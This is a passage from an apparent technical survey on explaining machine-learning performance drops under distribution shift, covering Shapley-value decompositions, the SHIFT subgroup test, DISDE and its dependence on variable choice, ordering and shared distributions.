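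Their method first divides the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and later ones Z, such as diagnoses. The joint distribution splits into

P(W) P(Z | W) P(Y | W, Z)

and replacing the source factors with the target ones in this order divides the drop into three parts. The method then divides the parts for Z and Y among the individual variables in Z, using *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they share out a joint gain among players. The Shapley value of a variable is the average amount it adds to an explanation, over all the orders in which one could add the variables.

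Suppose a change in diagnosis A alone explains 50% of the variation in how much accuracy changed between groups of patients, a change in diagnosis B alone explains 20%, and both together explain all of it. A adds 50 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 65%. B's Shapley value is (20 + 50) / 2 = 35%.

The difficult step is defining a shift in only one variable. If one hospital's patients are older and have higher blood pressure than another's, perhaps only age changed and blood pressure rose as a result, or perhaps both changed separately. A causal graph would settle this, but developers rarely have one. Feng and colleagues assume that the chosen variables come before the others, so if age is chosen, changing it also changes blood pressure as the source data would predict.

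For a change in Y given X, the method models the new risk as a function of the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen variables. Dropping the remaining variables would make the rule for Y appear to change even if nothing had shifted. Both forms are hypotheses, so the method scores a variable by how well its hypothetical shift reproduces the observed pattern of losses.

### Losses concentrated in a subgroup

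An average can also hide a large loss in one group if other groups improve slightly. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test for such groups with a method called SHIFT. The user sets a minimum group size and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the group that seems most affected, and the rest to test whether covariate shift or concept shift pushes that group's loss above the limit. If so, it tests whether a shift in a few variables could explain the loss.

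Singh and colleagues trained a network on health insurance data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where accuracy fell by 13.7 points. A group containing half of the Louisiana records lost 19.4 points to concept shift. Demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of shift. Updating the model with only those variables, and only for the affected group, raised the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one) from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining for everyone reached 73.0%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

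Their second case is more convincing because they found the cause. A readmission model's performance fell 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup containing 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients, covariate shift accounted for a drop of 15.4 points. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both covariate and concept shift, which suggested that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals. The researchers found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant drop from covariate shift.

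SHIFT flags a variable when the test *fails* to reject it as an explanation. With little data, the test may fail to reject many wrong explanations, so someone still has to check the flagged variables, as Singh and colleagues did with the emergency visits.

### Other recent uses

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the WhyShift software to run DISDE on a pretrained model for tables. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values and subgroups defined by a decision tree to explain changes in a model's predictions, rather than its accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) studies how source accuracy changes when a model trained on shifted data replaces the old one. It bounds the change with four terms, including a penalty for covariate shift. Because it assumes that Y given X stays fixed, it can't attribute any of the change to concept shift.

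*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to consumer surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. The simulated panel can differ from real customers in its mix of people or in the answers they give. Suppose 70% of the simulated shoppers are young, compared with 40% of the real customers. In reality, 30% of young customers and 10% of older ones would buy a product, which is 18% overall. In the simulation, the figures are 50% and 10%, which is 38% overall. The paper's formula attributes 6 points of the 20-point error to the wrong mix of people and 14 to the wrong answers. Reweighting the panel to the true age mix gives 26%, which is still 8 points too high. Correcting the remaining error requires answers from real people.

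### What the split depends on

The choice of variables can change the diagnosis. In the pneumonia outbreak, the error of a model that never predicts pneumonia rises from 1% to 20%. DISDE attributes all 19 points to the change in class frequencies if we apply it to the label instead of the inputs, but attributes 11.8 points to a change in Y given X if we apply it to coughing. Both attributions are correct, as were both of DetectShift's splits of the outbreak.

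The order of the changes matters too. If the drop is split between the change in how many people cough and the change in Y given X, the share attributed to Y given X is 17.8 points when Y given X is changed last and 8.9 when it is changed first. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a causal graph of how scans arise, where order also matters, and averages over the orders with Shapley values. In the outbreak, averaging would attribute 13.3 points to Y given X.

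DISDE doesn't require choosing an order, but it does require choosing a shared distribution, S. One alternative makes S proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). In the example with three age groups, this changes the parts from 1, 5 and 7 points to 1.7, 5.7 and 5.6, so unfamiliar inputs are no longer the largest part. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky found that this choice had little effect on their conclusions in practice.

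The result also depends on the model being evaluated, so it doesn't measure the shift alone. In the hidden-factor example, the model that predicted 1 lost 20 points of accuracy, but one that predicted 0 would have gained 20. Gains and losses can cancel across inputs, so the part of the drop attributed to a change in Y given X can be zero even when Y given X has changed. Chen and Xia's measure avoids this problem by comparing the labels directly.

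DISDE needs target labels, though evaluating a model may take far fewer labels than training one. It compares only two distributions at a time and handles only average losses, which excludes the F1 score and worst-group accuracy. It can't be used if the source and target share no inputs.

A large part in the decomposition doesn't identify a cause either. Accounting for English proficiency nearly closed the gap in Puerto Rico, but proficiency may partly stand in for other differences, such as the kind of employer. The size of a part also doesn't predict how much a remedy will help, because the decomposition holds the model fixed and a remedy changes it. In the milder age experiment, the two input parts added up to 7.2 points, but reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points.
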